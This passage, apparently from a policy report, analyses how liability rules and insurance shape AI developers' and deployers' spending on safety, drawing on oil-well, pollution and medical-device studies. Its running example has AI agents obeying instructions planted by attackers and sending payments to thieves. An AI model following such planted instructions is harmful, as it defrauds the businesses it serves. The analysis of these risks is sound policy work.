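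This will matter more if open models become as capable as closed ones. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

If only developers are liable, deployers have a reason to use models whose developers nobody can sue. In the running example, a developer that must pay for the residual loss adds 20 cents per task to its fee. If the loss falls on outsiders, a deployer can avoid that charge by switching to a free foreign model, even if that model follows planted instructions more often.

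Under residual developer liability, the deployer pays first and the developer covers only what the deployer cannot. A solvent deployer therefore couldn't reduce its liability by switching to a riskier model from a foreign developer, and would owe more in damages if it did. An insolvent deployer would still gain by switching, since neither it nor the foreign developer would pay the victims in full. Lawmakers could extend liability to the cloud company that hosts the model, but a deployer could avoid this by running the model on its own computers.

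### How much could the largest developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI developers would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, if they faced a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most a single company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout judged that many start-ups probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to ask their investors for more money.

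Those figures are from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since become much richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of that money. Anthropic could also pay for the $50 billion failure in the earlier example, so it would have good reason to buy the $20 million safety measure.

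But Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. If a disaster drove away its customers, it might be unable to pay for it. Its suppliers could then claim compensation alongside the victims, leaving less for each. The suppliers could, however, reduce their losses by selling the computing power to someone else.

A company's owners can also lose more than its cash. In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, shareholders would rather pay damages than let the firm go bankrupt, as long as the damages are less than its market value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic might go public at a valuation above $1 trillion. Owners of a company worth that much would have a strong reason to prevent a $200 billion failure, even if the company couldn't pay for it in cash. The incentive is weaker if the disaster would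 also destroy most of the company's value. That could happen to an AI company because much of its value is in its algorithms and its staff, who can leave.

Trout previously described judgment-proofness as the AI industry's main problem, but now thinks other pressures, such as the race for market share, are at least as important. The standard model includes a firm's present assets but not its future profits. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is an intuition about two unusual people, not evidence. A small deployer with little money and few prospects is closer to Shavell's model.

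Large developers can pay damages for ordinary prompt injections and hallucinations. In the running example, the ten deployers together lose $10 million a year without precautions. Even if one attack worked on a million businesses at once and cost each $20,000, the total would be $20 billion, which the richest developers could pay. When a large developer doesn't compensate victims of these failures, the reason is usually the contract or the limits of liability law.

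The largest developers could pay damages for anything short of a catastrophe. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic's present cash would cover about 13%. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of damages can't directly encourage a developer to prevent it. Trout suggests that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two share causes.

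## Does liability insurance strengthen or weaken the incentive?

Liability insurance covers the damages a policyholder owes, up to a limit, in return for a yearly premium, so a small deployer that couldn't pay a $5 million judgment itself can buy a policy that would. Victims become more likely to collect, but the policyholder loses less when its agent hurts somebody. Insurance therefore weakens the incentive to take care if the premium is the same however careful the policyholder is. But if the premium falls when the policyholder takes more care, insurance can restore an incentive that limited assets had removed.

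### Premiums that depend on care

Suppose one deployer in the running example is liable for everything its agent does, and the developer has done no research. Controls cost the deployer $100,000 a year and reduce its losses from $1 million to $500,000. The deployer buys full insurance from a company that can't tell whether the deployer has controls. The controls now save the deployer nothing, so it drops them. The insurer expects this and charges $1 million. Moral hazard has made the deployer itself worse off, because without insurance it would have paid $600,000 for controls and damages together.

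An insurer that can check for controls will charge a deployer $1 million without them and $500,000 with them. The deployer then saves $500,000 by spending $100,000 on controls, as it would if it were uninsured.

An insurer that can't check the deployer's precautions may leave part of each loss with the deployer, but the incentive depends on how the loss is split. The deployer has 50 successful attacks a year, which cost $20,000 each without controls and $10,000 each with them. With a deductible of $10,000 per attack, it pays $500,000 a year either way, so it still has no reason to buy controls. If it instead pays a quarter of every loss, the controls save it $125,000 a year and it buys them. The deductible does reward switching to a safer model, since reducing successful attacks to 20 would cut the deployer's payments from $500,000 to $200,000.

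### Why poor firms buy too little insurance

Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* why people who can't pay for the harm they might cause rarely want to insure against it. Suppose someone with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Uninsured, they expect to lose $1,000. If they buy $1,000 of cover for a fair premium of $100, they expect to lose $1,090, which is the premium plus a 10% chance of losing their remaining $9,900. The insurance money would go to the victim, who wouldn't otherwise have received it, so the buyer gets nothing for the premium.

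The law can require such people to buy insurance. The small deployer with $1 million of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm wouldn't pay $8,000 for controls that halve that chance. If it must carry $5 million of cover and the insurer checks for controls, installing them cuts its premium from $50,000 to $25,000, so it buys them. If the insurer can't check, the controls save the deployer nothing, and it won't buy them even for $3,000, which it would have paid without insurance.

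Premiums can also reward the developer for making a safer model. A model that halved the chance of harm would save this deployer $25,000 in premiums, so the deployer would pay up to $25,000 more for it. The deployer wouldn't need to judge the model's safety, because the insurer would have done so. This could solve the problem De Chiara and colleagues identified, in which developers don't invest in accuracy that buyers can't see.

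Insurance that covers only part of a judgment can still make a poor firm less careful. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 who could owe $1 million for an accident buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000. An accident would still ruin them, but after paying the premium they have only $170,000 left to lose.

### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets?

A government could instead ban firms from a risky activity unless they own enough to pay for accidents. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care firms take, but that either may be better if they can't.

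In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and taking care doesn't reduce the risk. The activity is worth $5,000 to two-thirds of people and $15,000 to the rest, so only the second group should do it, because the expected harm is $10,000. Requiring people to have $50,000 in assets deters the first group, since anyone with that much expects to pay at least $5,000 in damages, but it also excludes poorer people who would gain $15,000. Compulsory insurance costs $10,000, so it deters the first group and admits anyone in the second who has $10,000.

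In another example, care costs $2,490 and cuts the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50,000 to lose reduces their expected loss by $2,500 by taking care, so they take it. An insurance requirement high enough to keep out poorer, careless people would leave this person with only about $46,000 after the premium. Care would then reduce their expected loss by about $2,300, which is less than it costs, so they would stop taking it. An asset requirement works better here because it doesn't reduce what people have to lose.

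Both kinds of rule shut out some people whose activity is worth its risks. Somebody with $8,000 can't buy the $10,000 policy in the first example, even if they would gain $15,000 from the activity. Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be lower than the full harm. The problem is smaller for firms, which can borrow against future profits to pay the premium. But a new AI company with no customers may struggle to find a lender.

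Shavell also argues that these requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product. His argument supports requiring deployers to insure against harm to strangers but not against harm to well-informed business customers. For consumers who can't judge a chatbot's accuracy, the case for requiring insurance is weaker than for strangers but stronger than for those business customers.

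### What can an insurer observe?

An unfixable vulnerability at least gives an insurer a steady supply of data. A small business that suffers about one successful attack a year can't learn much from its own experience. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would see about 1,000 attacks a year if they all used the ordinary model and about 400 if they all used the safer one, and could set premiums accordingly.

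However, the data soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so claims records cover systems that few people still use. They suggest that insurers base premiums partly on test scores, as cyber insurers can do with simulated break-ins, and adjust premiums for a system's design and safeguards. Developers could also help insurers track how policyholders use a model and whether their controls work.

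An insurer would have to test the whole product, not just the model, since the same model can be much safer in one product than in another. Such tests cost money, and a small policy may not justify them. EconoFact notes that assessing cyber risk can require intrusive access to a company's internal systems, and a company may resist giving that access for AI too.

Most insurers do much less than this. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes a 2025 survey of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Insurers in the survey collected little data on how their customers used AI and often couldn't tell whether they used it at all. The report recommends independent verification of AI systems and had funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes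 it. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

Incident records are also hard to use. CSIS notes that losses range from about C$800 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, and concludes that a premium based on the average would be a guess. But it blames all these losses on models that confidently generate false content, although the Anthropic dispute was about how the company obtained books. Losses from a narrower category, such as payments diverted by prompt injection, should vary much less, and an insurer could estimate them if companies reported them consistently.

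### One model, many claims

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $5 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $50 million. If the claims are unrelated, a year with more than 20 of them will come less than once in 500 years, so $100 million will nearly always cover them.

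Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that someone finds an attack that works on all of them. The insurer still pays an average of $50 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one, so it needs access to $5 billion. If investors want an extra 4% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect another $200 million, and the premium for each deployer rises from $50,000 to $250,000.

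Real portfolios fall between these extremes, but three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses (CSIS). Software can cause the same problem within one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole defective production run, turning one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims.

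Ordinary prompt injections are easier to insure against, because attackers aim them at different companies and most fail. The danger is a new injection that nearly always works, because nobody can rule one out and it would expose every company using the model on the same day.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude shared risks that they can't yet insure, such as losses from failures at the developer that supplies the model. This may keep insurers solvent, but it could also remove the developer's reward for safety. If a policy doesn't cover failures of the underlying model, a safer model won't reduce the premium much, so deployers would save money by adding controls but not by choosing a developer that does more safety research.

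### What policies cover in late 2026

Most businesses with AI insurance didn't ask for it. Their general liability, professional and cyber policies cover some AI losses because the wording doesn't mention AI. Lyons says coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies, and that insurers haven't priced it. This is the worst case for incentives, because a business pays the same premium whether it restricts its agent or lets it read every file.

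Insurers are preparing to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a description of them from ISO's parent company.

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
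|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 47 defines the term to include any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. If a furniture company used a chatbot to draft assembly instructions and a shelf fell on a customer, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a plaintiff could cause a defendant to lose its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

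CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April 2026. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. But a lawyer Jergler interviewed expects insurers to start using them soon, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading and that most clients hadn't checked their policies.

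The exclusions would not affect the $20,000 thefts in the running example, because general liability policies mostly don't cover purely financial losses. A deployer would need a crime policy or a cyber policy that covers stolen funds, and CSIS says most companies don't carry crime insurance. Even if a company does, its policy may cover thefts by outsiders who break in but not payments that its own agent made.

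Specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees with a customer on a target accuracy or error rate and pays if the system misses it. Armilla covers hallucinations and other poor performance, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but only to companies that meet its safety standard for agents, and outside testers check compliance every quarter. AIUC's policy comes closest to Shavell's case of an insurer that can observe how much care the policyholder takes, although how much it reduces harm depends on how well the tests match real attacks.

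These policies mostly suit companies that build or control their own AI systems. AXA XL's cyber extension, for example, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. CSIS observes that a small business relying on another company's model therefore has the fewest options. It can't inspect the model, its contract with the developer caps what it can recover, and its general policy may soon exclude AI.

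CSIS argues that many businesses will treat uninsurable uses of AI as if they were illegal. That would be wasteful when the agent is useful. But if insurers had been covering the risk without charging for it, losing that cover gives a deployer that can afford its losses a stronger reason to buy controls. A deployer that can't afford them gains little incentive, and its victims lose their best chance of compensation.

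### Insurance for the developers themselves

Small deployers may struggle to pay high premiums, but developers have the opposite problem: they could pay, but insurers won't sell them enough cover. According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. That is 1.5% of the roughly $20 billion that Trout gives as the most one company can insure commercially. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Semafor reported that part of the money would come from the company's own funds.

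Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might also lack the expertise. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it is consistent with what insurers say about their own limits.

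A rich developer can still have a strong incentive to prevent failures when insurance is scarce. If Anthropic has to pay a $1 billion judgment from its own $131 billion, it has that incentive without needing an insurer to monitor it. Insurance could add an incentive only for losses larger than the developer can pay, and insurers say they can't cover those losses.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive may save tax and set money aside for claims. But unless it buys cover from outside insurers, the same owners still bear the loss, and no independent company gains a reason to inspect the developer.

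### Can insurers make AI safer?

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two conditions for insurance to reduce harm overall. The first is that something other than insurance already makes firms careless, because insurance can't improve on adequate care. Trout finds several such causes among leading AI developers, including the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and safety research that rivals can copy. The second condition is that insurers do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create, for example by inspecting firms, refusing to cover careless ones or paying for safety research.

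Trout expects insurance to help least with small risks and with accidents that hurt a product's own users, because customers already punish firms for those, and to help more with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. By this reasoning, insurance would do little about everyday hallucinations. It may help more where buyers can't judge a model's accuracy, since an insurer could judge it for them.

Trout proposes that governments require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The requirement would exclude routine losses, and developers could not meet it using only a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout thinks the mutual is unlikely to form unless governments require the insurance, and that it would work best under a law that made developers liable without proof of fault.

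A single insurer could pay for research that no developer would fund alone. For example, if a $4 million method would save each of two developers $3 million, neither would fund it, but a mutual insurer that covers both would save $6 million in claims. Competing insurers have less reason to fund such research, because a rival's policyholders would benefit too. Competing insurers may also underprice the risk to win customers. But with a single insurer, nobody else can correct its mistakes, and developers that own it might prefer lenient inspections, although each would also pay for the others' accidents.

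*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers both developers and businesses that use agents, and is more optimistic about private insurers. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. Insurers would need to share incident records, model disasters that hit many customers at once, agree on safety standards and contract terms, and keep testing systems after selling a policy. They cooperated in a similar way in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues expect the largest disasters to require other arrangements as well, including a developers' mutual and government backstops.

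Both works come partly from people with a stake in the answer. Trout works for AIUC, and employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the second report. Trout says AIUC didn't fund the first paper.

Sceptics object that insurers want to reduce their payouts, which isn't the same as reducing harm. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow security requirements, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had good tools for checking their customers' security. AI insurers could build such tools, but they will face the same temptation to sell cheap policies and ask few questions.

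The running example shows how an insurer might prefer legal protection to safety. Suppose the developer has done its research, and a deployer without controls causes its customers $400,000 of losses a year, all of which the insurer pays. Controls cost $100,000 and would save the insurer $200,000. New contract terms that defeat half of the customers' claims would also save it $200,000 and cost only $10,000, but they prevent no harm. Once the terms are in place, controls would save the insurer only another $100,000, which equals their cost.

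The objection is weaker for insurance that pays for the deployer's own losses. If an agent sends its deployer's money to a thief, there is no lawsuit to avoid. The insurer can still dispute the claim, but to pay less while honoring the policy, it has to help prevent the theft.

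## Has liability changed safety spending in other industries?

Insurers have little experience with AI agents, but economists have measured how oil and gas producers in Texas responded to a rule, in place since 2002, that requires them to have coverage for clean-up costs. Other researchers have studied polluting factories and medical devices.

A firm that faces more liability can take more care with methods it already has, pay for research into new ones, or withdraw by closing, refusing some customers or handing the dangerous work to someone else. In the running example, the deployers take care by using their controls, and the developer does research to cut the attack success rate from 5% to 2%. The developer would be withdrawing if it stopped selling to companies whose agents read strangers' email. All three responses can reduce a firm's own accident count, so we can't tell from a fall in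 accidents alone which one the firm chose.

### Handing dangerous work to small firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that make people ill years after they were exposed. A large company that expects such claims can pay a small company to do the dangerous task, and the small company may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern for hazardous materials at work. Firms facing legal exposure did fewer stages of production themselves, and small firms' production grew.

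Hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways besides liability. Congress also created a federal workplace safety regulator in 1970, and small firms may have multiplied partly because inspectors visited them less often. A count of small firms also doesn't show whether more workers fell ill.

Chemical companies similarly seem to put their most polluting activities in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 American businesses owned by the 67 largest chemical groups. But a group might own a polluting subsidiary because it bought a company that already had a polluting plant.

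The long delay before workers fell ill made this kind of avoidance easy. A business usually notices a stolen payment much sooner, so a small AI deployer can't count on closing before the claim arrives, though it may still have too little money to pay.

### Insurance for Texas oil producers

Owners are supposed to seal, or "plug", an oil well when it stops producing, so that it doesn't leak into groundwater. Before 2002, many small Texas producers could go bankrupt and leave the plugging to the state. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a 2001 law made producers buy private coverage for damages beyond their own assets. Insurers based each producer's premium on its finances and safety record, so careful producers paid less.

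Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the requirement. Each producer became subject to it when renewing its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare the output of firms already under the rule with that of firms not yet under it.

A fifth of these firms had revenue below about $27,000 a year, while plugging one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The table shows Boomhower's estimate of the share of established producers that left the industry.

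| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Firms that left before the rule abandoned about eight unplugged wells for every 100 leases they operated, compared with about 2.5 for firms that left afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5% on average, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

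The blowout figure is the least certain because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms and instead compared the whole state before and after the law. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a control reduces the estimated fall to 51%, with a wide margin of error.

Part of the improvement came from firms leaving, since those with the worst records were among them. Some of the rest came from better practice, which required no invention because plugging a well is an old technique.

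An AI agent's weaknesses are more like blowouts than abandoned wells. An owner can end the risk from an abandoned well by plugging it, but no driller can eliminate the chance of a blowout. Blowouts still fell by half or more after insurance was required, so insurance requirements can probably reduce a risk that nobody can remove, at least where many firms had been too poor to care about it. A similar rule for AI deployers would probably drive some of the smallest out of the market. Total harm would fall only if the firms that took on their customers ran safer agents, as the larger oil producers ran safer wells.

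The rule only partly solved the problem in Texas, because required coverage helps only up to its limit. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells there had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or had ceased to exist. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes Weatherly, a bankrupt producer that left the state to pay almost all of a $10 million shortfall. Weatherly had paid its top executives $8.6 million in the year before it failed.

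Producers can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. A deployer could likewise sell its riskiest agent business to a company with no assets to lose, unless the buyer had to insure it too.

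### Factories whose parent companies stopped paying

Texas made firms bear more of their losses, whereas the US Supreme Court let some companies bear less in its 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The case concerned a federal law that makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* explains that, after the ruling, a parent company pays for its subsidiary's pollution only if it ran the polluting facility itself or if a court sets aside the legal separation between the two companies.

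Some regional appeals courts had held parent companies liable more readily than the ruling allowed, so it changed the law only in their regions. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to compare subsidiaries. They found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, and that less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase. Sussman (2019), in a commentary on the paper titled *Discussion*, reports that production-related pollution control fell by 15% to 17%.

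The plants polluted more even though production didn't change, because they made less use of the methods they already had for reducing pollution. This is the clearest evidence here that how careful firms are depends on who pays for the harm. Firms can reduce pollution by degrees, as they can with prompt injection, so the finding suggests that a company running AI agents through a subsidiary with few assets would spend less on filters and monitoring than one that had to pay the subsidiary's debts.

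An increase of 5% to 9% is small compared with the hundredfold differences between AI models' failure rates. But the ruling changed only the conditions under which parent companies had to pay, not their subsidiaries' own liability. Regulators can also test soil and identify who polluted it, whereas someone whose records leak may never learn which company's AI agent was responsible. AI firms therefore have less liability to escape.

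### Does liability lead to more research?

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s by what each spent on product liability insurance. Firms with higher liability costs did more research up to a moderate level of costs, but less at very high levels. The paper estimated that liability increased the average firm's research spending, relative to its size, by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid claims.

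The study's weakness is that it compares different firms at one time. A company that keeps inventing risky products will have a large research budget and expensive insurance even if neither causes the other. The study also counts all product research, including work on new features that may not improve safety.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) has a better comparison because it follows states as their laws changed. Between 1985 and 2005, many states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering. Patents for medical instruments fell by roughly 14% as a result, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute, whereas they should have risen if liability discouraged invention. A doctor who fears a lawsuit will pay for a device that makes injuries less likely, so a cap on damages reduces demand for such devices. The fall was largest in the medical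 fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim.

Doctors in this study resemble AI deployers. They use a product that someone else designed, they pay when it hurts a patient, and the manufacturer earns more by making it safer. The result supports the argument that liability for deployers can fund research by developers. But doctors can read clinical trials and rely on a regulator's review, while deployers often can't tell how safe a model is. States also chose when to pass their caps, and the conditions that led a state to pass one might have affected its inventors too.

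The caps had no apparent effect on the number of highest-quality patents. If AI is similar, deployers' liability might lead to many modest improvements, such as a better filter, but not to a new kind of model that keeps instructions separate from data. This is a guess based on one industry, but it matters for a weakness that only a new method could remove.

### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

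Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a case in which liability greatly harmed innovation. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after surgeons found its implants breaking apart inside patients. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars in total from supplying it. Patients who couldn't collect from Vitek filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont instead. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

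DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. It leaves out jaw and breast implants, because their failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Patents for the materials used in implants didn't fall, even at DuPont.

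In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability for medical implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting recovered within about five years, though implant makers had also been looking for other materials. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they don't fully subtract the cost of injuries those devices might have caused.

Their model explains why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. Suppose the material costs nothing to make, and what buyers would pay for a unit is spread evenly between $0 and $1. The supplier does best by charging 50 cents, and half of the buyers buy. If each sale also brings an expected legal cost of *l* dollars, the best price becomes

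(1 + *l*)/2,

and the share who buy becomes (1 − *l*)/2. With a legal cost of 20 cents, the price is 60 cents and 40% buy. At $1, nobody buys at any price that covers the cost, so the supplier leaves. If most of its revenue comes from other markets, it has nearly as much reason as before to improve its materials.

An AI developer also sells one general-purpose product to many businesses it knows little about. If a small deployer goes bankrupt, its victims will look for a richer defendant. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. A developer that became liable might refuse to sell to hospitals or banks, or demand indemnities that only large deployers could honour.

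DuPont could easily stop supplying materials for medical implants because those sales made up a negligible share of its revenue. An AI developer could likewise drop a risky niche, but it could hardly stop selling to businesses altogether.

An AI developer can also reduce the danger, because it influences how often its model obeys planted instructions. DuPont had no cheap way to make its material safer in the jaw implants Vitek had decided to use it for. In the running example, with the deployers' controls in place, the expected loss is 50 cents a task without the developer's research and 20 cents with it. If the developer is liable for that loss, a task worth 40 cents to the deployer is worth serving only after the research. Unlike DuPont, the developer then has a reason to invest in safety, because the research lets it keep the customer.

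The comparison with DuPont is much closer for losses that only a deployer can prevent, such as those caused by giving an agent needless access to a payment system. It is also closer for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it loses control of the model much as DuPont lost control of its material.

### Lawsuits against device makers themselves

Device makers that face lawsuits over their own products also temporarily apply to sell fewer new devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits. Cases lasted about seven years on average. While a case was active, the company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category. The drop was about half as large for competitors in that category. Applications in other categories were unaffected,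 and those in the affected category recovered soon after the case ended.

The companies' patenting didn't slow during litigation, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. A smaller share of the incident reports for the new devices they did introduce involved injury or death. Lawsuits therefore appear to suppress innovation if one counts only product launches, but not if one counts only patents.

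Both safety measures are rough. Galasso and Luo identified safety patents by searching for words such as "safe" and "failure", and they didn't know how many patients used each device. Other differences between sued and unsued products could also have affected the comparison, although analyses of two regulatory changes that affected the number of lawsuits gave similar results for product launches.

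One likely reason for the delay is that a plaintiff may use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. AI developers might hesitate to release a defence that exposed what their previous model lacked for the same reason. A seven-year delay would be far worse in AI, because developers replace their models every few months. The extra safety patenting also faded when the lawsuits ended. A temporary increase may be enough for a defect that engineers can eliminate, but prompt injection needs continuing research because attackers keep finding new wording.

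Lawsuits also depended on what outsiders could see. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of medical device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that companies with more public reports were more likely to be sued, but that hidden reports made no difference. AI companies hold most of the records of their agents' failures, so a stricter liability rule may change little unless victims or their lawyers can learn about those failures.

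A 2008 Supreme Court decision barred many lawsuits under state law over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. Liability had apparently been keeping some risky devices off the market. Whether patients were better off without those devices depends on how many people they would have helped and how many they would have hurt.

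### Software, where flaws also remain

Researchers have few changes in software liability to study, because software companies have long disclaimed most damages in their licences and the economic-loss rule blocks many of the remaining claims. Software security might otherwise be the best guide to AI, since programmers expect any large program to contain flaws that nobody has found.

American states require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. These laws give companies a reason to improve their security, because sending notices is embarrassing and expensive. They also let recipients protect themselves, for instance by watching their bank accounts. A fall in identity theft after a state passed such a law therefore wouldn't show how much more care companies were taking.

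Many data breach notification laws excuse a company from sending notices if the leaked data was encrypted. Encryption is a sensible precaution, but staff who trust it may become careless about other security measures. Similarly, a law that excused AI deployers from liability if they installed a particular filter could lead them to give their agents broader permissions.

Ordinary software is also an imperfect guide because vendors can usually repair a known flaw, and a patch can close it for good. Training an AI model to resist one published prompt injection blocks only one of endlessly many attacks, so customers would need to test the model repeatedly with new attacks to learn whether it had become more resistant.

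## Why do developers spend on these risks today?

Contracts cap what AI developers owe, the economic-loss rule blocks most suits over stolen money, and victims often can't tell which model leaked their records. If developers cared only about damages, they would spend almost nothing on prompt injection. Yet prompt injection attacks fail far more often against the newest models than against their predecessors.

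### Attack success rates from one model to the next

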